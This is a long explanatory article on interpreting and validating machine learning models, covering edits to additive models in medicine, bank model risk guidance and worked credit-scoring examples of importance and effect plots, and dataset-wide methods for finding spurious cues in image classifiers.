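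Another physician edited a model, trained on data from 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The physician removed several dips in risk at high body temperatures, fearing that a child whose temperature fell within one might miss treatment. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said. The edits also favored false alarms over missed cases, which would be wrong for a disease where unnecessary treatment does more harm.

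These results do not show that edits help patients, because they come from stored records. A good edit may lower accuracy on those records, which contain the effects of past treatment. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and track its performance there. A convincing test would compare patients whose doctors used the edited model with similar patients whose doctors used the original.

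Experts may also disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, recruited through the website of a software library for additive models, to try the tool on a loan model. The model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt, and five participants found this plausible because such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them because "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." One of the two also worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they liked.

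In engineering, such edits have become part of the method. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, adjusts the curves of features whose physics is well understood. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training a full model, then pruning or extending it on expert advice, even though this may reduce accuracy.

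### Equally accurate models with different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting an additive model, along with two kinds of model that can combine features freely, on ten datasets including the pneumonia data. Four of the additive methods had an average AUC between 0.864 and 0.866, and the better of the two unrestricted models had an average of 0.866.

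Their curves could differ greatly. Chang and colleagues trained models on records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. A model made of smooth curves showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the explainable boosting machine that works on the most useful feature at each step showed almost none. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.743 and 0.745. The variant probably picked up the same information from features correlated with race, so a reader who checked only its race curve could wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial bias. The variant's error was 0.5% higher than the standard machine's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, though the second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 31 people.

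Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods, partly because these can reveal sudden changes that smooth curves miss. In intensive care data, the curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225, so a jump in a curve may come from the fitting method.

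*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) tested another dip in the same intensive care data, this one in the curve for a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen. Of 10,000 sampled additive models that performed about equally well, 7,012 showed the dip. In some of the others, the curve jumped upward instead. The paper suggests that very few patients had values in that range. Chang and colleagues had attributed the dip to healthy patients whose missing values had been replaced with the average. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because those replacements should have put many patients in that range, but the teams may have prepared the data differently.

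Better error bars would help readers judge jumps that are based on few patients. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to compute them without fitting the model many times. Better error bars would not settle which of several correlated features is responsible for an effect. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) built an example in which two different sets of three features predicted almost equally well, with errors of 0.528 and 0.539. They recommend showing experts several good models and urge restraint in calling additive models suitable for safety-critical uses.

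That objection applies mainly to people who treat a curve as a fact about patients. Caruana and colleagues had already warned that their curves were not causal and would change if they added or removed features. A developer deciding whether to release a model still needs that model's own curves.

### Language models as auditors

A language model can also look for surprises in the curves. TalkToEBM, a system from 2023 and 2024, gives a language model the graphs of an explainable boosting machine and asks it to describe them, point out surprises and suggest repairs. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) notes that TalkToEBM's developers did not test whether the surprises held in new patients.

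They ran such a test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was given only predictions, not curves. They trained four kinds of model, including explainable boosting machines, on stroke patients from a large trial, and added one artificial flaw to each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script found all 24 flaws, but its writers knew which kinds to look for.

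GPT-6 Astra also reported an average of 22.5 problems per run on the explainable boosting machines, against 1.5 on logistic regression. Across all models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in tree-based models. The eight models without planted flaws yielded 601 unexpected relationships. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Most of the unexpected relationships were therefore unreliable as medical evidence, even when they described the model accurately, and an expert who reads curves by eye has reason to be equally cautious.

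### How data scientists read the plots

An exact plot is useful only to someone who reads it correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists read model plots correctly. Eleven data scientists at one large technology company each explored a model that predicts income from census data. Six used an additive model and its curves, and five used SHAP plots of a model made of many decision trees.

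The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. Predicted income spiked at 38, but only four of the eleven participants found this suspicious. One user of the additive model wasn't sure why the spike was there but decided it "makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

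In a later survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw the real plots. The others saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the rearranged versions had less confidence in the model, but were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. In the whole sample, about two-thirds leaned towards deployment. Only 1.9% could accurately describe what the score axis meant on the plots of single features, and nearly half did not understand it at all.

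Users of the additive model read the plots more accurately than SHAP users, with less mental effort, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. More experienced participants also read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. The underlying models and the plot designs both differed, so the study compared two combinations of model and plot design.

Participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues saw the dataset only briefly. Most of the first group barely knew it, and the survey participants could not explore it themselves. A physician reading a curve about asthma has more reason than these participants to object to it. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people understand a model well because it is readable. The design of the plots may be part of the problem. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) points out that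 they range from smooth curves to jagged steps, and that some are harder to interpret than others.

### Large tables, images and text

Even with tabular data, a model can be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their additive model had an AUC of 0.783, about the same as the best competing model, but it contained more than 4,000 terms. They instead gave local explanations for three patients, showing the six most influential terms for each.

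A single pixel in an image has no fixed meaning, so a curve for it would not be informative. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) did use an explainable boosting machine to search satellite images for overshooting tops, the domes that rise above severe thunderstorms. The approach depends on a small number of features that a person can understand, and the curves do not show whether those features leave out something important in the image.

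Text poses a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) applies the additive form to text that already has some structure. Adding up contributions from the parts of a document can show how much each part matters, but the language model's processing within each part is no easier to interpret.

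## Validating credit models at banks

At large American banks, staff who did not build a model usually validate it before the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. From 2011 they used the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks.

### Three elements of validation

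The main principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough influence to get a model changed. The agencies divided validation into three elements:

- Conceptual soundness. Validators examine the model's design, its data and the evidence for its choice of variables.
- Ongoing monitoring. They confirm that the bank is using the model as intended, and that changes in products, customers or markets have not made it unsuitable.
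- Outcomes analysis. They compare predictions with what happened, for example on loans from a period that the developers did not use.

Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), validators were to analyse how the chosen variables affect a model's outputs. This is close to a global explanation, though the guidance does not use that term. They were also to try extreme values, check whether small changes in inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in outputs, and vary several inputs together to look for interactions. After release, the bank was to track how often its staff overruled the model, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. The agencies expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

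### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with a much shorter one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text keeps the three elements. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model before validating it if it gives closer attention to the model's limits. Monitoring still means checking whether the model performs as expected while products, clients and markets change.

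The agencies mention explanation once, in the passage on conceptual soundness. They write that evaluating a model's theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical for others. They do not define those measures, name a method or set a minimum standard.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the earlier threshold was $1 billion and that the detailed passages on overrides and on comparison with benchmark models were removed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change to national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

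SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Global explanations are an established procedure at American banks, but this guidance does not oblige any bank to produce one. SR 11-7 was also only guidance, but Orrick reports that people applied it more strictly than the agencies had intended. In June 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI.

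A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Conventional machine learning models that score applicants remain in scope, but a language model that assessed loan applications would not be. In November 2026 the OCC covered part of this gap with a framework for its examiners, also nonbinding, which deals with credit decisions among other uses and calls AI "Super Intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists explainability as one of several factors a bank may consider when classifying a system's risk.

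Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). That objection is about local explanations, which a validator's checks on a model's general behaviour do not provide.

### Ranking features when income and loan size move together

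Validators can run many of these checks with PiML, a free toolkit. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that several financial institutions have adopted the toolkit since its launch in May 2022. PiML can train readable models, including additive ones, and test any existing model using that model's data and predictions. Its global explanations include permutation importance and partial dependence, both of which can mislead when features are correlated.

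An invented bank shows how. It never lends more than one year's income, and its applicants form three equally large groups:

- people who earn $40,000 and borrow $20,000;
- people who earn $80,000 and borrow $60,000;
- people who earn $120,000 and borrow $100,000.

The bank's model predicts the chance of default. For every loan within the limit, its output in percent is

$$\text{risk}=14-0.1\times\text{income}+0.05\times\text{loan},$$

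with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Higher income lowers the predicted risk and a larger loan raises it. The training data contained no loans above the limit, so training did not determine the output for them. Suppose that the model returns 2%.

A validator would usually begin with an importance ranking. To compute permutation importance for income, the toolkit shuffles the income column, which produces every pairing of income and loan equally often:

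| Income | Loan $20,000 | Loan $60,000 | Loan $100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 11% (real group) | 2% (impossible) | 2% (impossible) | 5% |
| $80,000 | 7% | 9% (real group) | 2% (impossible) | 6% |
| $120,000 | 3% | 5% | 7% (real group) | 5% |

Three of the nine pairings break the bank's own rule. Suppose the model's predictions are correct for the three real groups. Shuffling then raises the mean squared error by 21.7 squared percentage points, and slightly more than half of that increase comes from these impossible applicants. For a second model that made the same predictions for everyone who could apply, but returned 20% instead of 2% for the impossible applicants, the increase would be 61.7.

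Zhu and Apley (2025) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that SHAP scores in their usual form have the same weakness. One remedy is to shuffle income only among applicants with similar loans. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* favours this conditional version, but Zhu and Apley think its tendency to understate the importance of correlated features is an equally serious fault. At the invented bank, everyone with the same loan has the same income, so the conditional shuffle changes nothing and income gets a score of 0, even though it appears in the model's formula.

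Which error matters more depends on whether the correlation will last. If the bank keeps its limit, the model's outputs for applicants the limit rules out are irrelevant. If the bank later raises the limit, some of those applicants will become eligible, and the model will predict a 2% risk of default for a person who earns $40,000 and wants to borrow $100,000. A validator should therefore examine such cases separately, in the extreme-value tests, and exclude them from a score meant to describe current applicants.

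### The direction of each effect

Next, the validator checks whether each feature moves the prediction in a plausible direction. Partial dependence, shown in the last column of the table above, goes from 5% to 6% and back to 5% as income rises, so a reader would conclude that income hardly matters. With the second model, which returns 20% for impossible applicants, partial dependence would fall from 17% to 12% to 5%.

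The marginal plot is simpler. It averages the predictions for real applicants at each income, so it avoids impossible applicants. Its averages are 11%, 9% and 7%, a fall of 2 points for each additional $40,000 of income. This is half the 4-point fall that the formula gives, because people with higher incomes also take larger loans, which raise their risk.

Accumulated local effects avoid both errors. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defines the effect of feature $j$ as

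$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x)=\int_{z_0}^{x}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(z,X_{-j})}{\partial z}\,\middle|\,X_j=z\right]dz-c .$$

The derivative is the local effect, the change in the output when feature $j$ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. The formula averages this change over the applicants who have that value of the feature, then adds up the averages from a starting point $z_0$ near the lowest value. The constant $c$ shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. Since tree-based models have no useful derivatives, the practical version uses differences across intervals:

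1. Cut income into intervals, here $20,000 to $60,000, $60,000 to $100,000 and $100,000 to $140,000.
2. Take the applicants in the first interval, who borrow $20,000. Keep their loan fixed and move their income from the bottom of the interval to the top. The predicted risk falls from 13% to 9%, a change of −4 points.
3. Repeat for the other intervals. With a loan of $60,000 the risk falls from 11% to 7%, and with a loan of $100,000 it falls from 9% to 5%.
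4. Add up the changes. The curve starts at 0 and reaches −4, −8 and −12 at the tops of the three intervals.
5. Read the curve at the three real incomes, which lie halfway along the intervals. The values are −2, −6 and −10. Subtract their mean, −6.

| Income | Partial dependence | Marginal plot | Accumulated local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5% | 11% | +4 points |
| $80,000 | 6% | 9% | 0 points |
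| $120,000 | 5% | 7% | −4 points |

Only the last column recovers the fall of 4 points per step. The calculation never used an applicant who exceeded the bank's limit, so the curve would be the same for the second model. The method also takes less computation than partial dependence.

### Where accumulated local effects fail

The result depends on the intervals. If the validator had used a single interval from $20,000 to $100,000, which contains the two lower groups, the calculation would move people with a $60,000 loan down to an income of $20,000, where they exceed the limit and the model returns 2%. Their risk would appear to rise by 5 points as income increased. Averaging this with the 8-point drop for people with a $20,000 loan gives −1.5 points across the interval, whereas the formula gives −8. Narrow intervals keep the comparisons realistic, but each contains fewer applicants, so the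 averages are noisier. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) describes a newer way of choosing intervals that accounts for how much the local effects vary.

Averaging can also hide interactions. For the toy model $x_1x_2$, the accumulated local effect is flat, just as partial dependence was. Separate curves for different regions of the data can show the opposing effects. Zhu and Apley's importance score keeps opposite effects from cancelling by accumulating the local effects along many separate paths through the data before any averaging, then measuring the variance of the resulting curves. In their tests, it gave nearly the same rankings as permutation and Shapley scores when a model's outputs away from the data were reasonable, and more accurate rankings when they were not.

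The left end of the curve comes from people with small loans and the right end from people with large ones, so if income matters more for one group, the complete curve does not describe any one person. Like every method here, it describes the model, not the causes of default. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with scurvy among sailors. A model trained on citrus consumption would attribute protection to citrus, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors because boiling destroys vitamin C.

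Partial dependence works well for independent features, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends it for them, but income and loan size are seldom independent.

### Surrogate trees, weak slices and retraining

A validator may also train a small decision tree as a surrogate, so that colleagues can read the model's main rules. A common measure of the tree's fidelity is the share of variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces. At the invented bank, a tree with one split, at an income of $60,000, predicts 11% below the split and 8% above it, and has a fidelity of 0.75. Adding a second split at $100,000 raises the fidelity to 1.

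A tree with perfect fidelity can still be seriously misleading. A tree that splits only on loan size, at $40,000 and $80,000, also reproduces the model exactly for all three groups. A reader would conclude that the model treats larger loans as safer, when the formula treats them as riskier. The validator can catch this by comparing the tree with the accumulated local effects, or by measuring fidelity on permitted but rare applicants, such as a high earner who wants a small loan.

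PiML also searches for weak slices, which are regions of one or two features where the model makes large errors. Suppose it finds 200 self-employed applicants with loans close to the limit, for whom the model predicted 14 defaults and 28 occurred. Chance would typically shift that count by between 3 and 4, so the gap deserves investigation. But a search through hundreds of slices will find some that look bad by chance, so the validator should check the finding on loans that weren't used in the search. The search can also miss a weakness that involves three features at once. PiML's other tests include adding noise to the inputs and measuring how much accuracy drops on populations unlike the training data.

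Finally, the validator retrains the model several times, on resampled records or with different random settings, and compares the explanations as well as the accuracy. One retrained version might have learned

$$\text{risk}=12-0.05\times\text{loan}.$$

This retrained model does not use income and predicts lower risk for larger loans. Its predicted risks for the three groups are still 11%, 9% and 7%, the same as the original's, so outcomes analysis on those groups could not distinguish the two models. For an applicant who earns $120,000 and wants $20,000, however, the original predicts a risk of 3% and the retrained model 11%. If the explanations change this much between runs, the data do not determine how the model should use the two features. The bank then has to collect data on the rare combinations or choose on other grounds, for example by requiring that predicted risk never falls as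 the loan grows. Sudjianto and colleagues list neither surrogate trees nor retraining among PiML's tests of existing models, so validators have to add both themselves.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

European law goes further than SR 26-2. The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. This classification creates duties for the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own model can have both sets of duties.

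The Act requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Their technical documentation must describe the system's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters, which comes close to requiring a global explanation. Providers also need a post-market monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Act does not prescribe a method for meeting these requirements, so a provider could in principle document a credit model with a misleading partial dependence plot.

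Applicants whom a decision significantly affects have a separate right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Answering such a request calls for a local explanation.

Banks have more time to prepare for the law's high-risk duties. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

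### Readable models or later explanations

Some researchers think banks should avoid the problem by using only models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 paper whose title begins *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*. Rudin argued that if an explanation matched a complex model everywhere, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it does not match everywhere, it is wrong for some applicants, and the reader may not know which ones. Rudin also disputed that more complex models are usually more accurate when the features are meaningful, as income and loan size are. Rudin proposed barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal was to require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable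 alternatives.

The main argument for complex models is accuracy. Zhu and Apley note that these models can be much more accurate than linear and logistic regression, and even a small gain matters to a large lender. A bank with $10 billion in loans would save $10 million if a better model lowered the share of money lost to default by a tenth of a percentage point. But logistic regression is a weak baseline. On the pneumonia data, additive models did at least as well as the tree-based models, and a bank can easily test whether the same holds for its own loans.

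Sudjianto and colleagues tend to agree with Rudin. They cite the 2019 paper on the pitfalls of explaining models after training, and consider readable models more likely to be conceptually sound. They also test readable models for poor robustness and for slices of the data where the model performs badly, since a readable model can still be wrong.

Anyone who reads $12-0.05\times\text{loan}$ in the invented bank's formulas can see that the model favours larger loans. With a complex model, a validator can discover this from accumulated local effects, but only by choosing that method, setting sensible intervals and examining that feature. Readers can also find faults in a readable model that nobody thought to test for, provided that the model is short enough and they are careful, though the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study often were not. Rudin's weaker proposal therefore seems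 a reasonable minimum for credit decisions. A bank that wants a complex model should train a readable one on the same data and show how much accuracy it would lose by using that instead. SR 26-2 already suggests comparison with other models as one check.

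## Finding what image classifiers rely on across a dataset

An image classifier's features are pixels, which have no fixed meaning, so a validator can't check them one by one as they could the named features of a credit model, such as income. The classifier may also rely on something nobody thought to list. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a well-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

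They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network that had already learned from a much larger image collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local patterns in several areas of the image and computes a weighted sum. On horses they did almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks images that contain a horse above images that don't.)

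The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were often brightest in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a copyright notice from an online collection of horse pictures. When the researchers edited the tag out of one of these photographs, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse.

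The tag was about as common in the test photographs as in the training photographs, so relying on it did not lower the test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

### Clustering the heatmaps

The researchers made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's output score and divides it among the pixels, working backwards one layer at a time. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation, then neuron $i$ receives

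$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 back to the first input and 2 to the second. The pixel scores add up to the original output.

Each heatmap is a local explanation that someone has to inspect. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of debugging for text models, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) name this effort as the main limitation of local explanations. A reviewer also has to remember hundreds of heatmaps to notice, for example, that a fifth of them highlight the same unexpected corner of the image.

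Averaging heatmaps is quicker, and it revealed the source tag because the tag was nearly always in the same place. The network's average heatmap was just a bright area around the centre, since horses appear in different positions and poses. Averaging caused the same problem in a study of facial expressions in video. An average also merges different ways of recognising a horse into one picture.

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups similar heatmaps before anyone looks at them:

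1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, such as horses.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a small grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells, and found that grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same result.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most, which produces a network of links. Let $W$ be the matrix that records which heatmaps have a link, and $D$ the diagonal matrix that counts each heatmap's links. Compute the eigenvalues of $L=D-W$, or of a rescaled version of it.
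4. Count the eigenvalues close to zero. If the heatmaps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. With a few stray links, four are still small and the fifth is clearly larger. This jump suggests how many clusters to look for.
5. Inspect some images and heatmaps from each cluster and work out what they share.
6. Add the suspected cue to some images, remove it from others, and see whether the output changes.

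The analysis found that the older classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. In one cluster of images, it relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. In the remaining two clusters, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it relied on the source tag. Clustering the photographs themselves did not isolate the tag, which covers very few pixels. Comparing the two classifiers' accuracy by class would have pointed to birds, dogs and sheep instead of horses.

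The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so finding it again shows only that the method can recover a known fault. Their result for aeroplanes is stronger evidence, because the clusters led them to a fault they had missed when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network, which was the more accurate classifier, needed square images, so the team's software padded photographs by repeating their border pixels. Around an aeroplane this usually produced a plain blue band, and the network had come to use the band as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

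Clustering works best for cues like these, which have a clear position. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) describes SpRAy as limited to well-localized biases. A colour cast over the whole image, for example, would not produce a distinctive bright spot in the heatmap. The result also depends on how the analyst arranges and groups the heatmaps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026), which repeats the horse analysis with newer tools, recommends looking at several arrangements first.

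### Starting from the errors

A developer can also start from the images the model gets wrong and look for what they have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a medical example in *Domino*. Models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Such models often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet and who need the diagnosis most. These patients form a slice, but hospital records may not show who had a drain.

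Domino, a method from Eyuboglu and colleagues, searches for such slices in three steps. It first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a model that was trained on captioned images and embeds pictures and text in the same space.

Next, it sorts the images into groups that have similar embeddings and similar errors. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. Domino chooses the groups $j$ to maximize

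$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}.$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the appearance of the images. Suppose a classifier predicts a bird in a photograph of an empty sky, and two equally large groups could contain this photograph. In group A, a mixture of skies, half the photographs have no bird and the classifier predicts a bird for half. In group B, which would alert a developer to the problem, 90% have no bird, yet the classifier predicts one for 90%. The photograph looks a little more like group A, with a density of 3 against 2. If $\gamma=0$, only appearance counts, and the photograph belongs to A with a probability of 60%. If $\gamma=1$, the scores are $3\times0.5\times0.5=0.75$ for A and $2\times0.9\times0.9=1.62$ for B, so it belongs to B with a probability of 68%.

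Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For group B, that phrase might be "sky".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with known slices from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and in others a correlation that the model had relied on did not hold. Domino found 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase described the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

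Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, and on those that involved correlations, it did worse than a simple baseline that sorted images by true label and prediction. This makes sense, because a classifier that mistakes skies for birds will produce false positives that mostly show skies. A developer who suspects a spurious correlation should therefore look through the false positives and the false negatives separately before trying a more complex method.

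Slice discovery also requires the model to make errors on the available data. If every horse photograph had carried the source tag, there would have been no errors on untagged horses to find. Even when there are errors, the misclassified images may all lack something, such as a drain or a tag, and a shared absence is hard to see in a set of pictures.

### Do the groups lead people to the right conclusion?

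A group of images is useful for debugging only if a developer can work out what it means. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The model detected everyday objects in photographs, and the study covered five kinds: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The researchers planted no faults, so participants were looking for naturally occurring errors.

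Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 images. Some groups came from Domino, some from a rival method called PlaneSpot and some from a random sample of the model's errors. Participants did not know which method had produced a group. For each group, they described the kind of image the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers then searched for images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that kind of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

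| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino clearly helped, but about one description in four was still wrong.

People could not tell which of their descriptions to trust. Johnson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many images in a group a description fitted and whether it was correct, although earlier researchers had judged their methods partly by how well the images in a group fitted together. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. This is probably because these methods select errors. A group might contain 15 photographs of giraffes behind fences in which the model missed the giraffe,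 and leave out 100 similar photographs in which it found the giraffe.

Participants also disagreed. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the two methods. The study was small and none of the participants knew the model, so a team working on its own product might do better. The team would still need to test each description on new images, including ones the model got right, before trying to fix the model.

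### Searching inside the network

Heatmaps and slices both start from particular images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start from the network's neurons instead. For each neuron $k$, their program collects the set $E_k$ of image patches that activate it most. A model $F$ such as CLIP embeds the patches, and the program averages the results:

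$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x).$$

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 30 patches per neuron were enough for a stable average. Since CLIP also embeds text, a developer can type "copyright notice" and list the neurons whose averages are closest to that phrase. Relevance scores then show whether those neurons contribute to the prediction.

The developer can also list the concepts that the network should use and those that it should not. The program compares every neuron with both lists and sets aside those that match neither. For a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues based the valid concepts on the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to judge a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and other features. The neurons that match neither list may be the most useful, since they can point to a cue that nobody suspected. Finding such cues is harder, and other researchers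 have studied the task by planting unknown spurious correlations.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the average of a neuron's patches may resemble none of those things. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could be applied to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are often easier to interpret. The search also relies on CLIP, so it may fail for specialised images that CLIP represents badly.

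Global explanations of an image classifier can become too long to read. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) start with small sets of image regions that are enough for a prediction. The classifier keeps at least 90% of its original score when they blur everything else, and no smaller selection from the set achieves this. They translate the regions into named parts, such as a bird's head and wing, and choose a short list of part combinations that covers most images of a class. They then check how many new images the list covers. A combination that covers many images may still not be specific to the class, because the same parts may be enough to predict another kind of bird.

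For a complex collection of scenes, such a list can contain thousands of rules. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the underlying local explanations in a database and lets people ask questions in ordinary English, such as whether the classifier relies on snow in the background to recognise wolves. A language model translates the question into a database query, and the answer includes figures and example images.

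A version of GLARE with a 9-billion-parameter language model returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 questions of the kinds it had trained on, but for only 35% of 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or structure. Nearly all of the failed queries still ran, often because the model had written a query for the closest kind of question in its training data. This is a serious weakness for debugging, because the user gets a fluent answer to a different question, though Vasu and Mangannavar regard it as graceful degradation. Showing the query next to the answer would help users who can read the query. The tests measured only how accurately the model translated questions into queries, so they don't show whether GLARE helps users find faults.

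### Repairing a network that confused neckties with smiles

In *DetoxAI*, Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues (2025) present a free software library for reducing bias in image classifiers after training. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes how the group used it to repair networks that detect smiles, after finding that they consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that the group used, neckties are closely associated with men, so the fault could lead to discrimination.

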